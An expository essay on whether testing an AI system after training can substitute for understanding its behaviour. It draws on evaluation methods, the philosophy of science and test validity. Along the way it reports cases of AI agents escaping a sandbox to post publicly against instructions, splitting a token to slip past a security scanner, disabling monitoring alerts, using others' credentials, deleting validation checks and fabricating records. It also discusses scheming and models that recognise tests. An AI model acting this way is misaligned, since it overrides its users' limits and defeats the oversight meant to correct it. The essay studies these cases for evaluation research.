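# Can testing an AI system after it is built stand in for understanding how it behaves?

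## What is post-hoc evaluation, and what would it mean to understand a system?

Post-hoc evaluation means finding out how an AI system behaves by testing or observing it after its developers have trained it. In most branches of engineering, designers work out how a machine will behave from its design, then run tests to check that they were right. Developers cannot do this with large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. So most of what developers, customers and governments believe about a new model is based on tests of the finished system and records of its use.

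OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which the company set an agent to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a command line. This one had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results on the public site GitHub as a "pull request" (a proposal to change the shared code). The agent found a real improvement to the training method. It then spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, found one, and opened the pull request. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other contestants had already seen the idea and built on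 it. The company says its existing tests had not captured the unwanted behaviour it saw from this model in internal use.

### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

A language model is, mathematically, a very long formula. It takes in text, cut into short units called tokens, and combines them with billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, to produce a probability for every token that could come next. Training starts from random parameters. The computer takes a passage from a huge collection of text, runs the model over it, and measures how badly the model predicted each token. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss,

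L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens in the passage and p is the probability that the model gave to the token xᵢ that in fact came next. A model that put probability 1 on every correct token would have a loss of zero. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the computer makes all of those small changes at once. Then it takes another passage and does the same again, an enormous number of times.

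This produces a system that continues text well but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it with further training steps of the same kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, notes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the grader is usually another AI model when the aim is good conduct. This grader works from a written specification. No programmer adds a line of code during this process that ranks the user's instructions above those on a contest page. A specification may contain such a rule, but only the training steps set the model's parameters. Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed".

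An engineer can work out from a bridge's drawings that it will hold a lorry heavier than any that has yet crossed it. The drawings give the dimensions and material of every beam, tables give the strength of the material, and the theory of statics relates both to the load the deck will carry. The developers of a language model have, in a sense, complete drawings, because they have every parameter in a file and know every arithmetical operation. But they have no counterpart to statics, because there is no known method for working out from the parameters how the model will behave across a whole class of situations. Anyone with the file can compute what the model will do with one particular input, but only by testing the model on that input.

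Researchers have identified some small mechanisms inside these models, in work that Pachocki compares to neuroscience, but they still cannot describe how a whole model works in a way that people can fully follow. He adds that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation (how what a model learned in training carries over to situations unlike those in training) and probably won't get one soon without help from more powerful AI. These remarks deserve more weight from a developer describing its own products than they would from a critic.

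Testing every possible case is not feasible either. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) treats a task as a space with one dimension for each way its instances can vary. A maze, for example, varies in width, height and wall layout. The number of tests needed for a given density of coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a coding agent's situations differed in only twelve respects, such as the programming language or the wording of the request, with ten settings for each, there would be a trillion combinations to test.

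### The main kinds of test

Evaluators distinguish capability, what a system can do at its best, from propensity, what it tends to do without direction. A capability benchmark is a set of problems with an agreed scoring rule. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, which is scored by the number of training steps. The record submissions that drew on the agent's pull request went from 3,030 steps down to 2,890.

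A propensity test puts a system in situations where it could act in several ways and counts how often it takes each action. A test of how often the system does what its developers intend is usually called an alignment test. For example, OpenAI measures how consistently its models follow its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave, and reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Most such tests are static evaluations, in which developers reuse the same tasks and scoring criteria across models to compare the results.

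Capability and propensity are easy to confuse in practice. Models before the speedrun agent never made the unauthorised post, so a simple count would have scored them as perfectly obedient. But OpenAI reports that those models were less persistent, found no hole in the sandbox and gave up on that part of the job. Their record may have come from a lack of skill, in which case there was no reason to expect more skilled models to match it.

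In red-teaming, people or other AI systems search for failures by trying to make the model misbehave, changing their approach as they learn what works. The news site Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that when OpenAI gave auditing agents large amounts of computing power for this purpose, they found models that had used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, or fabricated records without telling the user. One such case shows that the behaviour can happen, but not how often, because the searchers deliberately looked for the worst cases. When a search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort and skill went into the search.

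To estimate how often a behaviour will occur after release, developers need tests that are closer to ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most tests offer little evidence of this frequency, because they cover too few situations, choose unrepresentative ones, and generally look like tests to the model. They propose simulating deployment instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the developer takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes identifying details, deletes the older model's reply, has the new model write its own, and counts the unwanted behaviours in the new replies. Applied to past releases, the method would have given advance warning of "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as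 a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. After release, the developer can make the same count on real traffic to check the forecast. The method works only for fairly common faults, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Monitoring in use examines the system's real work instead of a simulation. In another case from the same long-running model, a security scanner blocked an attempt to use a login token. The agent split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, and it has since built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. Monitoring provides evidence from the situations that matter, but only after the system has begun to act.

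All of these methods can be black-box, using only inputs and outputs. White-box testing also uses the model's internal workings, especially its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe how their team compared a model before and after fine-tuning that made it misbehave. The team first used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, to find the features whose activity differed most between the two versions. White-box testing is still post-hoc because it too starts from a trained model. In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025) instead proposes evaluating the training process itself across many simulated environments to obtain a probabilistic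 guarantee about the process. Designing good simulations and paying for the computation remain obstacles.

### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Someone who asks whether OpenAI understands its speedrun agent might want to know what the agent did, what it will do, why it acted as it did, or how its behaviour would change if the agent or its situation were different. A complete log of the run shows what the agent did but very little else.

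One run is not enough to predict how often an agent would break out of its sandbox, because the next run may go differently even from the same starting point. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents to check its new safeguards, it warned that randomness and imperfect reconstruction could lead the model to a different action each time. Repeated runs help with prediction. If the agent posted publicly in 30 of 100 replays, an engineer could forecast a rate of around 30% for that set-up, but would still not know the cause.

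Several causes are possible. The agent may have treated the contest's instructions as overriding the user's. It may have lost track of the Slack instruction, since OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. Or it may have remembered the restriction throughout and worked around it to finish the job. These causes call for different remedies, but the commands in the log could be much the same. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, imagine a coding agent caught planting a bug in the code that monitors it. This looks like scheming, the pursuit of a hidden agenda, but language models often do odd things out of confusion, which calls for a different fix. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the difference matters in practice because a model that is deliberately subverting a control will get around a simple text filter, so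 its developers will need stronger and costlier measures. Developers can sometimes describe what an agent did but not explain it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts from an internal monitoring system, and Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, quotes the company as lacking "a satisfying explanation".

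Knowledge of change covers questions such as whether the agent would have stayed within bounds if the contest page had not mentioned GitHub. Researchers at Anthropic use such questions to grade explanations of a model's behaviour. The true causes are usually unknown, so the researchers test whether an explanation helps to predict what happens when someone edits the prompt. In one of their investigations, an AI investigator measured the effect of each edit over 30 responses. Changes to the system itself are harder to foresee. *Position* (2026), a paper on explaining shifts in model behaviour, cites a case in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts led a model to give harmful medical advice, such as discouraging people from seeking timely help.

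A person can also know what a change does without knowing why. An engineer might find by trial that repeating the Slack instruction every ten minutes stops the public posts, but be unable to explain it. OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale when it trained its model to remember instructions over long runs and found that the model then stayed aligned for longer. That is decent evidence that forgetting caused some of the failures, but it does not settle whether forgetting caused the post on GitHub.

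### What makes a measure a valid proxy

A proxy is a measure that stands in for something harder to observe. It is valid when it can replace that thing for a stated purpose and within stated limits. A proxy that is valid for one purpose can be useless for another. Burden gives the example of university entrance tests, which matter to admissions officers because they expect the scores to predict success there.

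Whether a test score is sufficient evidence depends on what it is used for. In Burden's notation, ψ(π, μ) is the average result of system π on task instance μ. A test score is the mean of ψ over the instances in the test, while a user cares about the mean over the instances that will come up in use. If one system scores 80% and another 50%, the first is probably better, so the score may be enough to rank them. Neither system is necessarily any good, because the test items may have been trivially easy. To infer an underlying ability from a score, evaluators need evidence that the test measures that ability (construct validity). They also need evidence that a result holds in other tasks and settings before applying it there (external validity).

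OpenAI could not observe scheming directly, so in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) it counted a proxy, "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Training against such actions cut their rate in the o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. These figures support comparing o3's behaviour on those tests before and after the training, but they are weaker evidence that the model schemes less. OpenAI cautions that rare but serious failures remained and that the models' growing ability to recognise a test may have distorted the figures.

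The other proxy is perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss L defined above. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better. He puts log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open problems in mathematics. He also concedes that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. A regulator could perhaps use perplexity as a rough index of general capability, but it does not show whether a particular agent will follow an instruction about Slack.

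In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described the company's whole approach as an attempt to learn how far it can trust a model in every situation the model might encounter. OpenAI cannot put the model in all of them, "so we rely on proxies", meaning evaluations and observations in more constrained settings. It regards how well these generalise to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. Whether testing can stand in for understanding therefore depends on which kind of understanding a decision requires, and on how much the situations it covers differ from those tested. Burden holds that the purpose of evaluation is prediction, because calling a system fit for purpose means forecasting that it will perform acceptably on instances nobody has tried. People who think well-made tests are enough for most purposes can accept that and ask only for a good record of forecasts.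 Their opponents reply that a forecast about a new kind of situation deserves little confidence without some knowledge of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

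## Can a record of behaviour count as understanding?

Long before language models existed, philosophers debated whether a record of behaviour can count as understanding, usually using doctors, computer simulations or imaginary machines as examples. Some hold that a good record is all anyone needs, while others hold that no record amounts to understanding, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A more moderate view is that understanding comes in degrees, so the question is how much of it a given set of tests provides.

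### The case that reliable behaviour is enough

The argument has two premises. The first is that people may reasonably rely on a process if they have good evidence that it usually gives correct results in the conditions in which they use it. The second is that tests can supply that evidence without any knowledge of how the process works. If both are true, good tests can justify relying on a language model that nobody can explain. Understanding the model would then be unnecessary for most purposes, but this does not make a test record a form of understanding.

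Medicine is the usual example. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics of opaque AI hold it to a standard doctors have never met, that of structural engineering, where experts can explain a design from known causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.

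London adds that trusting theory over evidence has done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because, among participants at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London concludes that a hospital will harm patients if it picks a less accurate diagnostic program because it is easier to interpret, and that the explanations it gains may be false anyway.

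London adds the condition that regulators should confine each system to the tasks on which someone has checked its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. One of his examples is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. A hospital could use the network to predict who would die under its normal practice, but using it to decide who could do without intensive care would be dangerous. London takes the case as an argument for careful validation, not for interpretable models. That seems right but incomplete, because the network's accuracy on past records would not have revealed the danger, which someone could recognise only by knowing why the patients with asthma survived.

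A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. An agent like the one in OpenAI's speedrun is one of the autonomous systems.

### Reliabilism and the problem of similar situations

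Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give the argument a general form. They write about computer simulations, which perform so many steps that no human could check them all. Their starting point is reliabilism, a theory of knowledge developed by Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had got lucky. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, can be put like this:

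S is justified in believing p at time t if S believes p as a result of m,

where S is a person, p is a statement about the results of a simulation, and m is a reliable simulation. S need not follow the steps inside m.

Traditional reliabilists do not require S to know what makes m reliable, but Durán and Formanek do, and they list four sources of evidence. First, researchers can verify that the program correctly solves its equations and validate its results against measurements. Second, they can check whether differently built models agree, which is called robustness analysis. For example, two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one put the share of people infected 5–10% higher. Third, researchers can draw on the past successes and failures of similar techniques. Fourth, they can draw on the judgement of experts, which Durán and Formanek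 consider weak evidence by itself.

Durán has since extended the account to algorithms in general. Reliabilists also argue, fairly, against those who want to look inside the system, that some insight into an algorithm's workings can add to trust but does not give sufficient reason to believe its results. This argument appears in an application of the theory to medicine, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

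Language models fit the account less well than simulations do. Verification compares a program with the equations its programmers meant it to solve, and nobody has written equations for how a language model should behave. A second difficulty is that reliabilists infer success in one situation from success in a similar one, and it is unclear which situations count as similar. Suppose the speedrun agent had already completed 500 coding tasks without leaving its sandbox. Those tasks resemble the speedrun if the relevant feature is that the agent was writing code, but not if it is whether a web page contradicts the user's instructions. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. The same event belongs to many types of process, each with its own success rate, and reliabilism does not specify which type to use. People can choose one for an espresso machine because they know roughly what affects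 the coffee, which is already a little knowledge of mechanism.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) tries to answer a different objection, raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Humphreys held that one error can be so serious that a system no longer counts as reliable, even if the error barely changes its success rate. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to store a 64-bit number in a 16-bit space. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

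Durán replies that in such cases the original grounds for calling the system reliable were inadequate, incorrect or missing. One remedy is to attach conditions to the claim, so that a face-recognition program counts as reliable only for uncovered faces. Another is to run the system again, since a serious error that recurs in independent runs is probably systematic. Both remedies are sensible, but someone has to think of covered faces before the program identifies the wrong suspect. The Ariane engineers could have found their fault in advance because they had readable code and knew how the new rocket would fly, whereas the developers of a language model have to guess which conditions matter.

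### Trust through questioning

People cannot inspect one another's brains either, but they still trust each other. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematical geneticist, draw on this in an article for Warwick Business School to recommend treating an AI system as a partner in dialogue, by asking for its reasons, changing an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and confronting it with what it said earlier. A developer might ask the speedrun agent what it would do if a contest page told it to publish its results, then reword the page and ask again.

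Chater and Myers acknowledge that a language model's account of its reasons may have no reliable connection with the computation that produced its answer. They reply that humans also invent plausible reasons after the fact, and cope by cross-examining each other and checking for consistency. But they accept that a capable system could pass every such check while deceiving its questioners, and that knowledge of the internals still matters greatly for safety. Their claim is about practical trust, and it is more persuasive for an assistant whose answers a user can check than for an agent working alone overnight. An agent's statement of what it would do about a contest page is also a separate piece of behaviour from what it does three hours into a task.

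The comparison with people has another weakness. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, observes that in practice everyone judges other minds by some form of Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, objects that a machine has to be judged on its behaviour alone, while there is always other evidence about a person. Someone who hears a stranger complain of pain also knows that the stranger has a nervous system, had a childhood and belongs to a species in which pain helps survival.

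### How far the drug analogy holds

A drug trial supports a claim about future patients because it samples people like them and because human bodies work in broadly similar ways. London acknowledges that patients in clinics often differ from those in trials, so doctors must guess how age or other illnesses will affect a treatment. Still, a coding agent may be given a task that resembles its tests less closely than a new headache patient resembles earlier ones. Developers also replace their models often, while aspirin is still the same molecule that was tested in the trials.

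Patients in a drug trial can respond to being tested, though the drug itself does not, because people who expect a treatment to work may feel better for that reason alone. Researchers deal with this by hiding who received the drug and who received a dummy pill. The equivalent for a language model would be a test that the model could not tell from ordinary use. Such a test is hard to build, and gets harder as models improve at recognising tests.

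The analogy works best for the kind of system London had in mind, such as a program that checks retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease. The input is always the same kind of image, doctors can eventually establish the right answer, and a hospital can compare the program with its own specialists. A general-purpose agent may have these advantages for particular jobs, but it has none of them across its whole range of work.

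A randomised drug trial is an experiment, so it can show that the drug caused an improvement, not merely that the two occurred together. Developers can likewise vary a prompt at random and measure the effect on a system's behaviour. Such a black-box test gives them some knowledge of what would change that behaviour, which is more than a record of successes provides.

### The case that behaviour leaves the mechanism open

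Some people think that no test record amounts to understanding. They argue that more than one mechanism could have produced the record, and that understanding a system means knowing which mechanism is at work. Konigsberg writes M(o) for the set of mechanisms that could produce an output o. A test reveals o, but not which mechanism in M(o) produced it. A correct answer to an algebra problem might come from applying the rules of algebra, from recalling a nearly identical problem in the training data, or from picking up a clue in the wording. More tests shrink the set by ruling out mechanisms that would have answered differently. But for any finite number of tests, some mechanisms will agree on all of them and disagree on the next.

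In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) gives the classic example, a machine that would pass a Turing test of, say, one hour. The judge has a keyboard with a limited number of characters and can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. The programmers list every opening remark the judge could type and write one sensible reply to each. Under each reply, they list everything the judge could type next, write one sensible reply to each of those, and carry on until the hour is full. The machine stores this enormous tree. During the test, it finds the conversation so far in the tree and prints the next reply.

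The machine would converse as well as an intelligent person for an hour, whatever the judge typed. But it doesn't work out any of its replies, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, can reply that no machine could store a response to every possible input. If the judge typed only 1,000 characters from a keyboard of 100, there would be 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, whereas the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any machine that could be built would have to produce sensible replies from far less storage, by exploiting regularities in language and in the world. It is at least plausible that intelligence consists in doing this well enough. *The Turing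 Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses this limit on size to explain how passing the test could be very strong evidence of intelligence even if the test fails as a strict definition of it.

McDermott (2013), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, disputes Block's lookup-table example even granting that the table could exist. A programmer might start with a computational model of a human mind and apply automatic rules that turn it, step by step, into a lookup table. Anyone who thinks the original program has mental states should then think the table has them too, so Block cannot simply assume that his machine lacks intelligence.

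Block accepts that the machine is physically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that his target is the claim that the right behaviour logically guarantees a mind, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute that. The size objection therefore doesn't affect his conceptual point. It also doesn't remove a more practical worry, because a language model can store many exam questions even though no machine can store every conversation. The model might recall some answers, work out others and guess the rest from the wording, and its total score would not show how many it got in each way.

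For someone deciding whether to release a model, the practical worry matters more. Block's machine would be perfectly predictable for an hour, whether or not it was intelligent. But a model that has memorised half of its test answers will do worse on new questions than it did on the test.

### What high scores leave out

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Millière applies this reasoning to companies that present high scores as evidence of intelligence. He connects the practice with Goodhart's law, the tendency for a number to stop being a good measure once people try to raise it. He argues that there are hard limits to what observers can infer about intelligence from behaviour, and that researchers should look for the mechanisms that produce it.

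Konigsberg traces the habit of judging machines by their behaviour to Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with whether they can pass for human in conversation. Before language models, on his account, evaluators usually tested a system on one kind of task and took the result as evidence of skill at that task alone. The engineers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, described it as a chess machine. Language models can take tests in almost any subject, so people are tempted to add up the scores and call the total intelligence. Konigsberg distinguishes claims about performance, such as "GPT-4 achieves 86% on MMLU" (a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects), from claims about a construct, such as the conclusion that GPT-4 understands language. Claims about a construct need their own evidence.

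He compares the field with behaviourism, the school that dominated academic psychology from the 1910s to the 1950s and admitted only observable behaviour as evidence. But the cognitive psychologists who followed still relied on behaviour. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Each additional 60 degrees between the drawings added about one second to the time people took. This suggested that they were turning one object in their minds until it matched the other. The experimenters inferred this from response times, without examining the brain, but they could not have inferred it from a count of correct answers.

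That weakens Konigsberg's strongest claim, that better benchmarks cannot solve the problem even in principle. His own evidence includes a 2023 experiment in which adding an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of that generation, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Such experiments still consist of questions and answers, though he treats them as a departure from behavioural testing. Well-chosen tests can narrow down the mechanism, even if they cannot identify it with certainty. The history of mastectomy also shows that a persuasive account of a mechanism can be false, so it too needs testing against behaviour.

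### Understanding as a matter of degree

If understanding consists of abilities, such as explaining what happened and predicting what a change would do, then people can have more or less of it. Experiments on behaviour provide some of those abilities, so tests can provide partial understanding. Whether that is enough depends on the decision at hand.

According to the philosopher Henk de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, which means roughly that they can see what would follow from it without doing the full calculation. A physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can tell at once that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure. The developers of a language model, by contrast, usually have to run it to find out what it will do. OpenAI's finding that its models remember instructions less well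 over long runs gives its engineers a small amount of understanding in de Regt's sense, because they can expect the models to break more instructions in a ten-hour task than in a ten-minute one.

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of machine learning, argues that how much people can learn from a model depends less on its complexity than on how much evidence links it to the thing it is supposed to be about. Scientists have good independent evidence that the look of a mole is related to skin cancer, so an opaque program that classifies moles can still add to their understanding. At the other extreme, Durán describes a neural network that its developers claimed could identify criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. They had no account of criminality that would connect it with the shape of a face, so the claimed accuracy explained nothing about crime. Sullivan's argument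 concerns what people can learn about the world through a model. It is less reassuring when they want to understand the model itself, because its complexity is then part of what they have to understand.

Test scores also need interpreting before they show much about ability. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone drew on an old distinction between competence, the knowledge or ability a system has, and performance, what it does under particular conditions. A child who knows the answer may misread the question, and an image classifier may fail because its input is blurrier than what a human eye receives. Firestone recommended giving humans and machines comparable limits before comparing them. A system may fail a test despite having the ability, or pass without having the ability a person would have used. Testing under many conditions makes it less likely that either result will be misinterpreted.

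A group led by the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan went further in 2019 and proposed a science of "machine behaviour", modelled on the study of animals. Biologists ask how a behaviour works, how it develops in the individual, what purpose it serves and how it evolved. Researchers asking these questions about the speedrun agent would start with the log of its actions, then examine the training that rewarded persistence and the commercial reasons for wanting a persistent agent. On this approach, watching behaviour is the start of an explanation and doesn't excuse researchers from asking about mechanism.

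### Could developers be made to show that they understand?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023 that evaluators should examine the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it understands what sort of model it has produced and why training produced it. Hubinger worried mainly about a model that behaves well in tests to hide other aims. To catch such a model, evaluators have to outwit a capable opponent, which might not be necessary if developers prevent it from arising. He accepted behavioural tests for capabilities, because further training on a task tends to bring out whatever ability a model has. He wanted developers to have to show more understanding as their models became more capable.

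The proposal does not require any particular method. A developer could rely on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, or on knowledge of how training shapes behaviour. The difficulty, which Hubinger acknowledged, is that nobody has a good way to measure understanding. He went through the main candidates and found problems with each:

- In causal scrubbing, researchers state which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, then scramble the rest and check whether the behaviour survives. Someone who declares that every part matters will pass without having explained anything. Researchers have experimented with a penalty for larger explanations, which helps with this but not with his other concerns.
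- Auditing games, in which investigators look for a fault that others have planted in a model, measure how good the investigators' tools are. They do not measure how well anyone understands the particular model up for release.
- A developer could predict how its model will behave in new situations and then check. But it could make good predictions by training a similar model and watching what that one does, which adds no understanding. Success on harmless predictions may also say little about the dangerous cases, which nobody can safely stage.

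Hubinger also pointed out that an explanation checked only on average, over a narrow range of inputs, would have the same weakness as an ordinary behavioural test, because it could hold within that range and fail outside it. In the discussion that followed, he suggested two partial measures. A developer might show that it can remove a fault by taking examples out of the training data, without adding any that train against the fault. This would be good evidence that the developer knows what the model learned from which data, but retraining a large model for each fault would be extremely expensive. Alternatively, regulators might ask only that developers explain every failure after it happens, which would be too late for any failure that cannot be undone.

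OpenAI would already have failed even that easier standard, because it had no satisfying explanation for why its agents switched off monitoring alerts.

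## What must hold before a score supports a claim about new situations?

Developers cannot yet show that they understand their models in the way Hubinger wanted, so release decisions rest largely on test scores. Anyone who uses a score to predict how a system will perform with other users or inside a product needs separate evidence for that prediction. Psychologists have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s, because they too measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

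### Validity belongs to a claim

An influential view in educational testing is that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of test scores, rather than to the test itself. The same score on a set of school arithmetic problems may justify the claim that a model can solve more problems of that kind, but not the claim that it can check a company's accounts.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies this view to AI and draws on the people who developed it, including the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. In 1955, they argued that researchers should study a construct, such as anxiety, through its predicted relations with other constructs and with things people can observe. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, we might expect high scorers to sleep badly before an exam, and their scores should fall after successful treatment. Each prediction that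 comes true is evidence that the questionnaire measures anxiety.

In 1995 Samuel Messick treated validity as one overall judgement about what scores mean and how people use them. Evidence for that judgement includes the content of the items, the way people arrive at their answers, and the consequences of using the test. In Michael Kane's argument-based approach, set out in 2013, testers write down every inference between the score and its intended use, and the assumptions behind each one. Each inference needs more support when the claim is more ambitious.

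### Content, criterion, construct and external validity

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover everything the construct includes. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) gives the example of a benchmark for "agentic tool use" that samples only what a program can score easily, such as how often the agent's calls to other software succeed. He also cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed in the EU's AI Act. Hallucination, the tendency to make things up, accounted for 61.6% of the coverage relevant to regulators, while self-replication and evading human oversight had none. These findings apply only to the benchmarks analysed, since specialised tests of self-replication exist.

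Many safety tests have a similar gap because they consist of single messages. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic advises developers on how to design, run and report such tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the company's warning that people draw harmful information out of a model little by little, so a model that replies well to the first message may not reply well to the fifth. Business Standard describes one of the company's examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Single-message tests cannot include such cases, where each question may look harmless but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

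Leaving out continuing conversations changes results, though single-message scores are still somewhat informative. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compares models on isolated requests and in continuing conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the model that came sixth on isolated requests came first in conversation, and the one that came third fell to eighth. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that most tests of how assistants respond to distress still use a single message.

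Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This covers more of the behavior the test is meant to measure, but it relies on the simulated user behaving like a real one. In an experiment that Caban cites, an agent's success rate at retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

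Criterion validity is how well scores agree with an independent standard, such as later performance in a job. Reynolds reports a study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires designed to measure sexism, racism and moral attitudes in people. The scores were related to one another much as psychological theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. But they did not correctly rank the models by their behaviour on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

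A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. To check this, evaluators compare its scores with other measures of the same property, which should agree (convergent validity), and with measures of other properties, which should differ (discriminant validity). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Its scores correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, so it may partly measure general ability.

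A bad scoring rule can also stop a test from measuring its construct. Anthropic points out that a model could do well on a refusal test by refusing every question about suicide, even though this would fail a user who needs help. Caban cites a set of airline-booking tasks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the tested conditions. The retail experiment also found that agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, so a shop that serves both groups could not rely on a success rate measured with only one. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative about settings the evaluators did not test.

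### From a score to effects in the world

A single decision can depend on all of these kinds of validity. In Reynolds's main example, a developer reports that a model scores highly on legal questions when each question comes with the documents needed to answer it. An employment-law firm in Ontario is considering a product built on the model. The product would search the firm's database and draft a one-page memo for a lawyer to check. Each step in reasoning from the developer's score to a conclusion about the firm's own clients requires different evidence.

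| Step | In the legal example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| From the test items to more items of the same kind | The model will answer new questions written to the same rules | Results on whole families of questions kept out of development; checks for leaked questions and unreliable scoring |
| From items to a capability | The model is good at legal reasoning | Tests of what the score should and should not be related to; evidence of how the model reaches its answers |
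| From the test to a new task | The product will write good draft memos | A sample of the firm's real requests, scored against answers that lawyers prepared independently |
| From drafts to a product with human review | The memos will be sound after lawyers have checked them | Scores for the same memos before and after checking, with a record of the corrections |
| From the product to its effects | Clients will be better served | Records of errors that reach clients or courts; a comparison with working without the product |

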